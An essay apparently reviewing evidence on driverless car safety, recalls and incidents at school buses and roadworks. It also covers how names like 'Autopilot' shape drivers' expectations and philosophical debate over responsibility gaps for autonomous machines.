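Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using reports from all American operators. In that comparison, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. The share was 44 per cent among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Having nobody inside doesn't affect how often the cars crash, and it benefits whoever would otherwise have been there. But the reduction in injury crashes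 isn't the same as the reduction in a passenger's own risk.

Companies other than Waymo don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates, so Jang compared types of crash instead, using a language model to classify the written reports. For every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car, there were about 12 in which a driverless car hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The pattern remained when Waymo's cars were excluded, though with a very wide margin of error. Crashes while turning across oncoming traffic also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These results describe the kinds of crashes driverless cars have, but they don't show whether any company other than Waymo has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

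### Cars that still need a driver

Partly automated cars are harder to assess. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports on Level 2 cars too, but crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, a presentation for NHTSA, Espeland (2026) explicitly makes no safety claims. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous enough to tire people's attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much, as Bainbridge would have expected.

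Insurance claims allow a rough comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. Compared with the latest cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

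By these figures, the latest cars had roughly 15 per cent fewer property claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than the average car. That is a modest improvement, and some of it may come from the kind of people who buy new cars. It also provides little evidence about drivers who supervise a car that steers itself, because many assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking, only act as a backup while a person drives. The person stays busy and keeps practising, so most of Bainbridge's problems don't arise.

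The IIHS data also include Level 4 cars that companies were testing with an employee on board. These cars had 53 crashes serious enough to report, and the automated car was the likely or possible main contributor in 4 of them. For cars with nobody at the wheel, it was the likely or possible main contributor in 19 of 105. The employees may have prevented some crashes that the cars would have caused. However, the numbers are small, the test cars may have driven on different roads, and nobody outside the companies knows how far they drove.

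### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some calculated that they were blocking the school bus and drove past it.

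Either rule would be reasonable alone. The software failed in how it weighed them against each other, and nobody was in the driver's seat to see that the bus was not trying to move. There were no collisions, but the police issued 12 citations, and Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that documented 19 such incidents in Austin alone, and asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times in question, as requested.

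A different failure followed in January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and four of them weren't following a Waymo car. People evidently break this law often, so a count of Waymo's violations doesn't show its cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

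The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update, which raises doubts about the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, and that the company says it has had no citations since March.

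Waymo's cars also had trouble with freeway roadworks. The Washington Times (2026), citing NHTSA documents, reports that cars entered construction zones near Phoenix six times in April, and that seven cars drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said that it accelerated to 70 miles an hour in the closed lane, that nobody answered his call for help, and that he couldn't jump into the driver's seat.

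NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or they failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began updating the software in June. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department said three cars had driven into restricted zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing the traffic behind it.

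Waymo then stopped driving on interstates across the country, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. It also issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company reported no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes, but it was still developing a remedy, which suggests that the June update had not solved the problem.

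### One mistake in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but a fleet of driverless cars runs on much the same software, so an update can give thousands of cars the same fault within days. The faulty school bus software reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo finished replacing it on 17 November. NHTSA estimated in October that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the cars may have driven up to about 18 million miles with the fault.

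Shared software also has an advantage, because a good repair reaches every car. Waymo installed its update in under two weeks, and nobody can correct the habits of thousands of human drivers that quickly. But the company must first notice the fault and find a repair that works.

An outside event can also disrupt many cars at once, as the 4 July fireworks did in San Francisco. During a blackout in the same city, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they could not cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Few such failures appear in crash statistics, because a car stopped at a dark junction can hold up an ambulance without hitting anyone.

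### Does the gain come from independence or from reliability?

The usual argument for removing human direction is that people drive drunk, tired or distracted and machines don't. The crash data fit this argument well. Waymo's cars rarely rear-end another vehicle or have single-vehicle crashes, both of which inattentive people often do.

When a company replaces a driver with software, it removes human control of the car and may also improve the driving. The figures comparing Waymo with human drivers cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The same cars might be just as safe without any independence if a remote driver steered them with perfect attention and no signal delay.

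Comparing equally independent cars helps to separate independence from competence. Waymo's taxis had no driver on city streets or in the closed freeway lanes, but they could handle one better than the other. Cruise, a former rival, also ran driverless cars. One of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise ended its driverless service in 2023. Both comparisons suggest that independence doesn't make a car safe unless the car is also competent.

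Independence can still improve safety. It avoids the delay of remote steering and some bad advice, such as the assistant's "No" in Austin. It also keeps a manufacturer from relying on a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. But these benefits depend on the car doing better alone. The car in Austin sent its question because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it might have driven past even without the assistant's answer.

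A defender of independence could reply that companies build reliable machines only when they have no driver to fall back on. A manufacturer that can hand every difficult situation to a person has less reason to build a car that can stop safely by itself. This is plausible, and it fits Bainbridge's complaint that designers leave operators with whatever they can't automate. But even if independence pushes engineers to make the car reliable, the passenger is safer because of that reliability. A company could also remove the driver before its car was ready.

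People also handle some situations well that cause trouble for driverless cars. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers too often treat variability in human behaviour as a defect, when many safety measures work because people can adapt. A driver who has never seen a particular police officer's gestures can usually work out that he wants her to wait.

The evidence therefore favours the view that the safety gain comes mainly from reliability within a limited domain. If so, someone or something has to keep the car inside that domain. A driverless car should help by recognising when conditions have changed, but some of Waymo's cars drove through roadworks without recognising them. California's regulator enforced the limit instead by closing the freeways to the whole fleet, much as NASA limited what its rovers could do alone.

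## Does the word "autonomous" change what users expect and do?

Drivers who have to supervise a car need to know that this is their job, and the name of the driving system is often one of the first things they learn about it. Names clearly affect what people believe such a system can do, but there is much less evidence that they affect how people drive.

### From a name to a driver's attention

Suppose a woman buys a car with a Level 2 system that the manufacturer calls "Self-Drive". The name suggests that the car does the driving, so she assumes she only needs to glance at the road occasionally. On most trips nothing happens to correct her, but one day the car fails to detect a stopped lorry while she is reading a message.

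She has confused two kinds of autonomy. The name accurately describes the car's independence from human direction, at least in the sense that nobody is turning the steering wheel, but she took it to mean that the car could operate reliably without supervision. George Nicols, a Toyota engineer who works on SAE International's standard, told Mobility Engineering that "autonomous" could also suggest "self-governance". That misunderstanding is less dangerous, because nobody lets go of the wheel out of a belief that the car has chosen its own goals.

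Any step in this chain can fail. A nervous driver may believe what the name implies and still watch the road, and a bored one may stop watching even though she knows she shouldn't. So surveys of what drivers believe can't show how they behave.

### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018. It covered five Level 2 systems, all of which required an attentive driver: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura both used. Each driver heard two of the names, without the brands, and said which activities would be safe while each system was running.

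In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for the other system names. Each name had about 800 answers, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Six per cent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

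However, the word may not explain the whole gap, because Autopilot was already famous in 2018. Some drivers probably recognised it as Tesla's and answered from what they had read in the news. An invented name would have been a better test of the word's effect. Many drivers also overestimated the other systems, although three of the four had "Assist" or "Assistant" in their names.

A name can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise used a camera to track the driver's eyes and did not require hands on the wheel, but at least two-thirds of the drivers asked about it did not think they could safely let go.

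The name "Autopilot" is defensible as a comparison, because pilots also have to monitor an aircraft's autopilot. But it can still mislead drivers who think an autopilot flies the plane by itself.

### Do descriptive names work better?

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested invented names, mostly modelled on real ones. Their 37 participants were colleagues at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, from outside its automotive engineering division. One group watched videos of dashboard displays with descriptive names and short reminders of the driver's role, while the other saw marketing-style names and no reminders. These are the names for the systems that drive without a remote operator, translated from German where necessary.

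| SAE level | Marketing-style name | Descriptive name | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligent Cruise | Adaptive Cruise Control | Steer and stay ready to brake |
| 2 | Premium Cruise | Assisted Mode | Supervise and correct |
| 2, hands off | Pilot Cruise | Assisted Mode hands-off | Supervise and correct |
| 3 | Ultimate Pilot | Automated Mode | You may disengage, but remain available to take over |
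| 4 | AI Drive | Autonomous Mode | You may fully disengage |

People who saw the descriptive displays correctly answered questions about their role 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the other group. Six of the 19 people who saw these displays could also rank the names by level of automation, while none of the 18 people in the other group could.

Everyone in the experiment had first read BASt's explanation of "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous" driving, the same words used in the descriptive names. Buyers who have never seen the explanation might do worse. More than half of the descriptive group also said they relied on the reminders, so the experiment can't show how much the names alone helped. The groups did not differ significantly on the question closest to behaviour, which was about which activities were allowed (53 per cent correct against 44).

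BASt reserves "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5, where the person is only a passenger. That is a sensible use of the word, but people did not reliably understand it. Both groups had a relatively low understanding of the Level 4 system, including the one that had just seen "Autonomous Mode" and a message saying they could stop paying attention.

### Do names change how people drive?

AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) reports an experiment in which people received different information about a real car before driving it on a Maryland highway with a researcher. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, some drivers received training that emphasised their own responsibility and the limits of a Level 2 system, while others learned mainly about its capabilities and how much work it would save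 them. The study concludes that subtle differences in information can have a powerful influence on drivers' expectations and understanding. This supports the idea that the word "autonomous" could change what users expect, though a training session contains much more than a name.

In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, regular users of Level 2 cars who trusted their cars more also did more non-driving tasks while the system was driving. Trust may have led them to do so, but someone who texts at the wheel every day without crashing may also come to trust the car.

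*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study, is more reassuring. Its participants tended to disagree that automation let them do more things unrelated to driving, and they were more cautious about using it in heavy traffic or on hilly, winding roads. The researchers considered the participants' trust well calibrated. But the drivers were describing their own behavior, and people who know they are being studied may be more careful than usual.

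Crashes don't show whether the name changes what drivers do, either. Federal investigators found that Autopilot was on when a Tesla hit a lorry in Florida in March 2019, killing its driver, and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. A driver might let go because of the name, or because the car has steered well for months. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give people the same car under different names and record where they looked over several weeks.

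### A car called Iris

Manufacturers can also suggest who is in charge by making a car seem like a person. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) describes an experiment in which 100 people used a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter explained these features from a script. The third had the same automated car, but it was called Iris, the experimenter referred to it as female, and a recorded human voice delivered much the same script.

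Overall trust was about half a standard deviation higher with Iris than with the plain automated car. This means that a random person from the Iris group would be more trusting than a random person from the other group about 63 per cent of the time. The difference was clearest in a crash that the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. People with Iris stayed calmer, judging by their heart rates and how startled they looked on video, although they did not report significantly more trust in the car.

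Staying calm in a crash also doesn't mean that a person was neglecting the road. Waytz and colleagues found that people in both automated cars looked away less than 3 per cent of the time. But each drive lasted only about six minutes, hardly long enough to get bored, so the experiment doesn't show whether Iris would make people less attentive on a daily commute.

Later research supports the result only in part. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* combines 66 articles with 5,903 participants and finds that humanlike features have almost no effect on trust overall (0.04 standard deviations, not statistically significant). But the effect varied by type of feature. Trust was 0.30 standard deviations higher with humanlike sounds, such as voices, and 0.48 lower with humanlike visual features. So Iris's voice may well have increased trust, but a face on the dashboard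 might have reduced it.

Humanlike language in product descriptions seems to matter less. In the first study of *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), people chose between AI products described in humanlike terms and products described in plain terms. When asked which they would personally trust more, they favoured the humanlike description in 51 per cent of 2,505 answers. The products weren't cars, but the result gives a reason not to assume that every suggestive word misleads people.

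Some cars now have talking characters, such as NIO's NOMI and MINI's Spike. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) points out that such an assistant is usually separate from the driving system. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the assistant may have to guess from what the car did, much as another passenger would. But because it speaks as part of the car, its guess sounds like an explanation from the driver.

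Hardin worries that people will feel betrayed when they discover that the assistant is separate from the driving system. He proposes experiments in which only some participants learn about the separation, but he has no data yet on how people would react. Giving the assistant real access to the driving system would make its explanations more accurate, but a passenger who complained about the car's caution might then persuade it to drive more aggressively.

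### California's case against Tesla

California took the best-documented official action on names. From May 2021, Tesla advertised its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also wrote that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

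According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's two main defences were that it had published many notices telling drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The second defence is a strained reading of an advertisement for something people were already paying for. The first is more serious, because it depends on buyers reading the notices and giving them more weight than the name.

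The administrative law judge who heard the case did not accept it. In the ruling, quoted by Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a person's constant attention, and that "This belief is wrong". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days each. The California DMV agreed about the violations but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

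California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla avoided a suspension and stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". But it also sued to overturn the false advertising ruling against it, arguing that the department never proved the names had misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

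Buyers who want their money back face a similar difficulty. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California owners sue Tesla together (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The owners could not show that they had all seen the same claim about their cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

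A misleading name can harm a buyer even if it never affects her driving. If she pays for a car that drives itself and gets one she has to watch, she has lost money. The DMV therefore didn't need evidence that the names caused crashes, and its ruling shouldn't be treated as evidence that they did.

### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

Tesla has gone further in Europe, where it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites in October 2026 while seeking approval in more countries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version that April and said that a car with the system "is not self-driving". TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that Tesla has dropped the old name in Britain too.

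Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. One covers businesses that use reserved terms to promote a vehicle the government has not authorised as self-driving. The other covers marketing that is likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself without anyone monitoring it. The second is broader because a company could commit it without using a reserved term, for example with a video of a driver reading a newspaper.

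In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems can do. *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 1,022 mobility professionals surveyed in ten markets thought some carmakers' advertising overstated driver assistance, and 30 per cent considered drivers' misunderstanding or misuse of it the leading cause of road safety problems. These are opinions rather than crash data, and the brake manufacturer Brembo supported the research.

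### Is the word worth defending?

"Autonomous" is well established in robotics, where readers of textbooks and conference papers know roughly what it means and aren't supervising a car. Replacing it with SAE levels would not end the confusion. An executive at the parts supplier Hitachi Astemo told Mobility Engineering that the user of a Level 4 car can't sleep in the back because the car may hand back control, but under SAE International's definition, a Level 4 car does not rely on its user to take over.

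Calling a driverless taxi "autonomous" also does little harm, because its passenger doesn't have to supervise the driving. At worst, she may not realise that the car sometimes receives guidance from a remote assistant.

Manuals are a weak remedy when buyers misunderstand how much attention a car needs from its driver, though the usual defence is that buyers learn this from manuals, warnings and experience. Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, but IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody".

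People do not always understand dashboard displays. In another IIHS study, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a Mercedes with driver assistance. Most did not understand what was happening when the system had not yet detected a vehicle ahead, even if they had received a short briefing on the display. The briefing did help them notice when the car had stopped steering.

Users can learn from experience that a system's name is misleading if the system makes frequent, harmless mistakes. A driver whose car drifts towards the kerb every morning soon learns to hold the wheel. If the system fails only once a year, she mostly learns that it works, and the name will seem accurate until the system fails.

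The defence is therefore reasonable for robotics and for vehicles without drivers, but weak for Level 2 cars. A manufacturer may lose little by giving up a suggestive name for these cars. Czupi and Shi's participants rated the descriptive displays slightly more desirable than those with names like "Ultimate Pilot", though with only 37 people the difference could easily be chance.

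## Does a machine's autonomy reduce the responsibility of people?

With today's driverless taxis and delivery robots, responsibility mostly passes from whoever would have been at the controls to the people who decided where, when and in what condition the machine would work. Some philosophers think that harms caused by autonomous machines can still leave a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed because a machine chose the act. When a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist, for example, there is no driver to hold responsible, and the people who built the car may not have known that it would behave as it did.

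### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division is fair because the operator knows what to expect from the operating manual, or from common knowledge in the case of candles, and so has control.

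Matthias thinks machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this division. In one of his examples, an elevator system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error before the sale, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

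Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a worse case, in which an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has a reason, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be unfair, like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine its choice. Putting the machine on trial would make sense only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. Sparrow holds that in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

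Together, the two papers give roughly this argument:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Some machines perform acts that nobody could sufficiently control or foresee.
3. Therefore, no person is responsible for those acts.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot bear blame or punishment.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

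### What "autonomous" means in each premise

The first premise is about people and does not mention autonomy. In the second, Matthias is mainly thinking of independence from human direction, combined with learning. He also relies on people's need for machines that work reliably without supervision. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose.

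Sparrow gets from the second premise to the third by using a more demanding idea of autonomy as self-government. He writes that a fully autonomous agent acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen, and that nobody else is responsible for what it does in pursuit of them. If a machine had this kind of autonomy, there would be some reason to stop blaming its makers for what it does, much as people stop blaming parents for what their grown children do.

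The argument fails if "autonomous" means independence in the second premise but self-government in the step to the third. A driverless taxi can choose a path around a parked van that none of its engineers could have predicted, but people still gave it the goal of carrying passengers. Popa makes a similar point in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* about software that monitors its users' mental health. The software may work out for itself which messages are warning signs. But if it overestimates the risk of self-harm when unsure, it does so because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and they can answer for that choice.

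Sparrow is aware of part of this problem. He accepts that existing weapons that find their own way to a target raise no new question, because the commander is responsible for them, as for artillery shells that land off target. He also denies that autonomy is just unpredictability, since armies buy "smart" weapons to hit the intended target more reliably. His argument is about future machines with ends of their own. But a machine that really chose its ends, and could reconsider them, would also be a better candidate for blame, which gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise.

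His answer is that a machine could fall in between, as child soldiers do. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the officer who sent him does not control what he does, but the child doesn't understand enough to bear full moral responsibility. The comparison is good, but it seems to count against the conclusion, because most people would blame an officer *more* for arming children. The officer may not be responsible for each shot as if he had fired it himself, but he is responsible for giving a rifle to someone whom he could not control and who could not fully answer for using it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers, even if it is not responsible for the executive's missed meeting.

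### Foreseeing a risk without foreseeing the act

Avila Negri (2021) points out in *Robot as Legal Person* that even machines under direct human control can produce unpredictable results. A man who drives an old van with worn tyres cannot say when it will skid, but he knows that it might. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user can't predict or control it, but she is responsible for the harm it does because she knew this and used it anyway.

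If a company runs 1,000 delivery robots and each has a one in 10,000 chance of knocking somebody over on any given day, the company can expect an accident about every ten days, even though nobody can tell which robot will hit someone next. The company has to justify running the robots despite this risk, perhaps by showing that delivery vans would injure more people.

Matthias rejects statistical answers of this kind because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. He is right that the company's statistics don't make anyone the author of a particular accident, but they do show that the company knowingly exposed people to a risk, and it can be responsible for that.

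This reply is weaker when a machine learns a kind of behaviour that nobody had considered, as the galloping dog did. The manufacturer then had no accident rate to consult. It could still have limited how much the robot could change its behaviour in a customer's home, or tested each change before allowing it. If it did everything a careful manufacturer could and the child was still injured, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That would be unfortunate but not new. Matthias himself describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm through no fault of its operator, and he says that society bears the cost of such accidents.

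### Only people delegate

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that responsibility stays with people because only people can answer for consequences and decide how much authority to give a machine. This is a good reason to reject "the robot did it" as an excuse from a company that chose to put the robot on the pavement, but it doesn't by itself show that the company deserves blame for everything the robot does there.

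A person could agree in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does, so that someone is always accountable. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the actions of military robots. A taxi company's chief executive could make a similar promise. It would give victims someone to turn to, and it might make her more careful about what she approved. But if a crash was truly unforeseeable, people might think it unfair to punish her, even though she had accepted responsibility. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, draws on John Danaher's work to separate who will pay from who deserves blame. Who will pay is easier to settle. Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where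 people want to see someone punished but no one deserves it.

### Person and machine acting together

Nyholm doubts that present robots act alone. He describes several increasingly sophisticated kinds of agency. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. An automated car can also follow rules, under the authority of people who can stop or alter it. But it cannot discuss criticism of its driving or defend what it did, so it lacks what Nyholm calls responsible agency.

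Nyholm therefore sees the car as the junior partner in a collaboration. He compares it to a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun and does most of the work, while an adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult is responsible because he started the robbery and is in charge of it. Nyholm thinks people similarly set a car's goals and oversee its performance. He accepts that there might be a real gap in responsibility if a military robot appeared from nowhere and joined a battle, but armies and manufacturers deploy their robots deliberately.

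Someone who doubts that a car can collaborate with people can reach much the same conclusion by treating it as a tool. It is harder to decide whether the person in charge was really supervising. The adult in the bank is watching the child and can intervene at any moment. An engineer who will correct a car's software next month cannot intervene in today's crash, and a taxi passenger chose only the destination. Both may belong to the "collaboration", but they have far less control than the adult.

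Nyholm admits that deciding *which* people are most responsible can be difficult, and suggests asking five questions about a car. Who supervises it? Who can start, take over or stop it? Whose preferences does its driving style follow? Who is best placed to watch it on the road? Who understands, at least broadly, how it works? De Jong objects that the answers may be five different people who aren't working together and may not even know of each other, such as a passenger and a software supplier. De Jong also worries that if everyone receives a little blame, the total may be too small for the seriousness of the harm.

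The second worry holds only if blame is a fixed quantity to divide, and often it isn't. A getaway driver's guilt, for example, does not halve the gunman's. The first worry is more serious, and answering it requires some way to tell who had the kind of control that matters for responsibility.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to describe that kind of control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep such control but did not agree on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it, adapted from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

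The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system's behaviour would change to match if the situation changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that could tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software had learned to look for snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

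The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he decided to drink, knowing he would drive.

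Neither condition requires anyone to steer. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city could keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. Conversely, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in every decision but may have no meaningful control. Control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore guilty.

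### Who answers for a crash at the roadworks?

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger on a wet evening. It reaches a side street where roadworkers have pushed a barrier half aside, stops, and sends a remote worker a query about whether the street is open. She sees a lorry coming out through the gap and replies that it is open. The taxi drives in at 20 miles an hour. A labourer steps out from behind a digger, and the taxi brakes too late and hits him, breaking his leg.

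Four months earlier, an engineer had found that the software was slow to recognise people standing partly behind construction machinery. He recommended keeping the fleet away from roadworks. The company's head of operations read his report but changed nothing, because she expected the remote workers to spot closed streets. Nobody told them about the weakness.

The taxi failed the tracking condition in this street. The passenger wanted to arrive without hurting anyone, traffic law protects people working on the road, and presumably everyone at the company would have agreed. The car should have slowed down if somebody might be behind the digger, but it would have driven the same way whether or not anybody was. The company could have met the condition by improving the software or by keeping the car out of places where it couldn't recognise people in time.

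Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out a difficulty with tracking: the relevant reasons do not always favour a single action. The taxi at the barrier could have waited for someone to wave it through, or turned round and made its passenger miss her train. Sensible people might choose either, so neither choice would show that the car had ignored a reason. The reasons more clearly favour slowing down when passing a digger.

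The tracing condition helps to separate the people involved.

| Person | Understood what the car could not do? | Could expect to answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | No | No, beyond choosing the destination |
| Remote worker | No, because nobody had told her | Yes, for giving a careful answer |
| Engineer | Yes | Partly, though he didn't decide where the cars went |
| Head of operations | Yes, from the report | Yes |

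The head of operations meets both demands, so there is no responsibility gap. She knew about the danger, had the authority to remove it and relied on people who did not know about it. The remote worker may deserve some criticism if she answered hastily, but her mistake was about whether the street was open, and she had no reason to think that the car would fail to notice a man there. The company can apologise, pay for the labourer's treatment and change its rules. The tracing condition still requires a person with the necessary understanding, which prevents everyone in the company from shifting the blame to the company itself.

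The case is harder if the head of operations, who knew that deployment was her responsibility, never opened the report and believed that the cars could cope with roadworks. The engineer knew about the weakness but thought that deployment was someone else's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case, with programmers and commanders, and say that there is arguably a gap because no one person meets both demands. But their condition also counts people who are *in a position* to understand. The head of operations seems to be in that position because she had the report in her inbox, and she can be blamed for not reading it.

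Now suppose that the engineer tested thoroughly and that no reasonable test would have found the fault. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, two of which are useful here. *Accountability* concerns who deserves blame or praise, and here perhaps nobody deserves blame. *Answerability* concerns who can explain and justify what happened. The head of operations still has to explain why the company put the car on that street and what testing she relied on. So even if nobody is to blame, the injured man can still receive an explanation and compensation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

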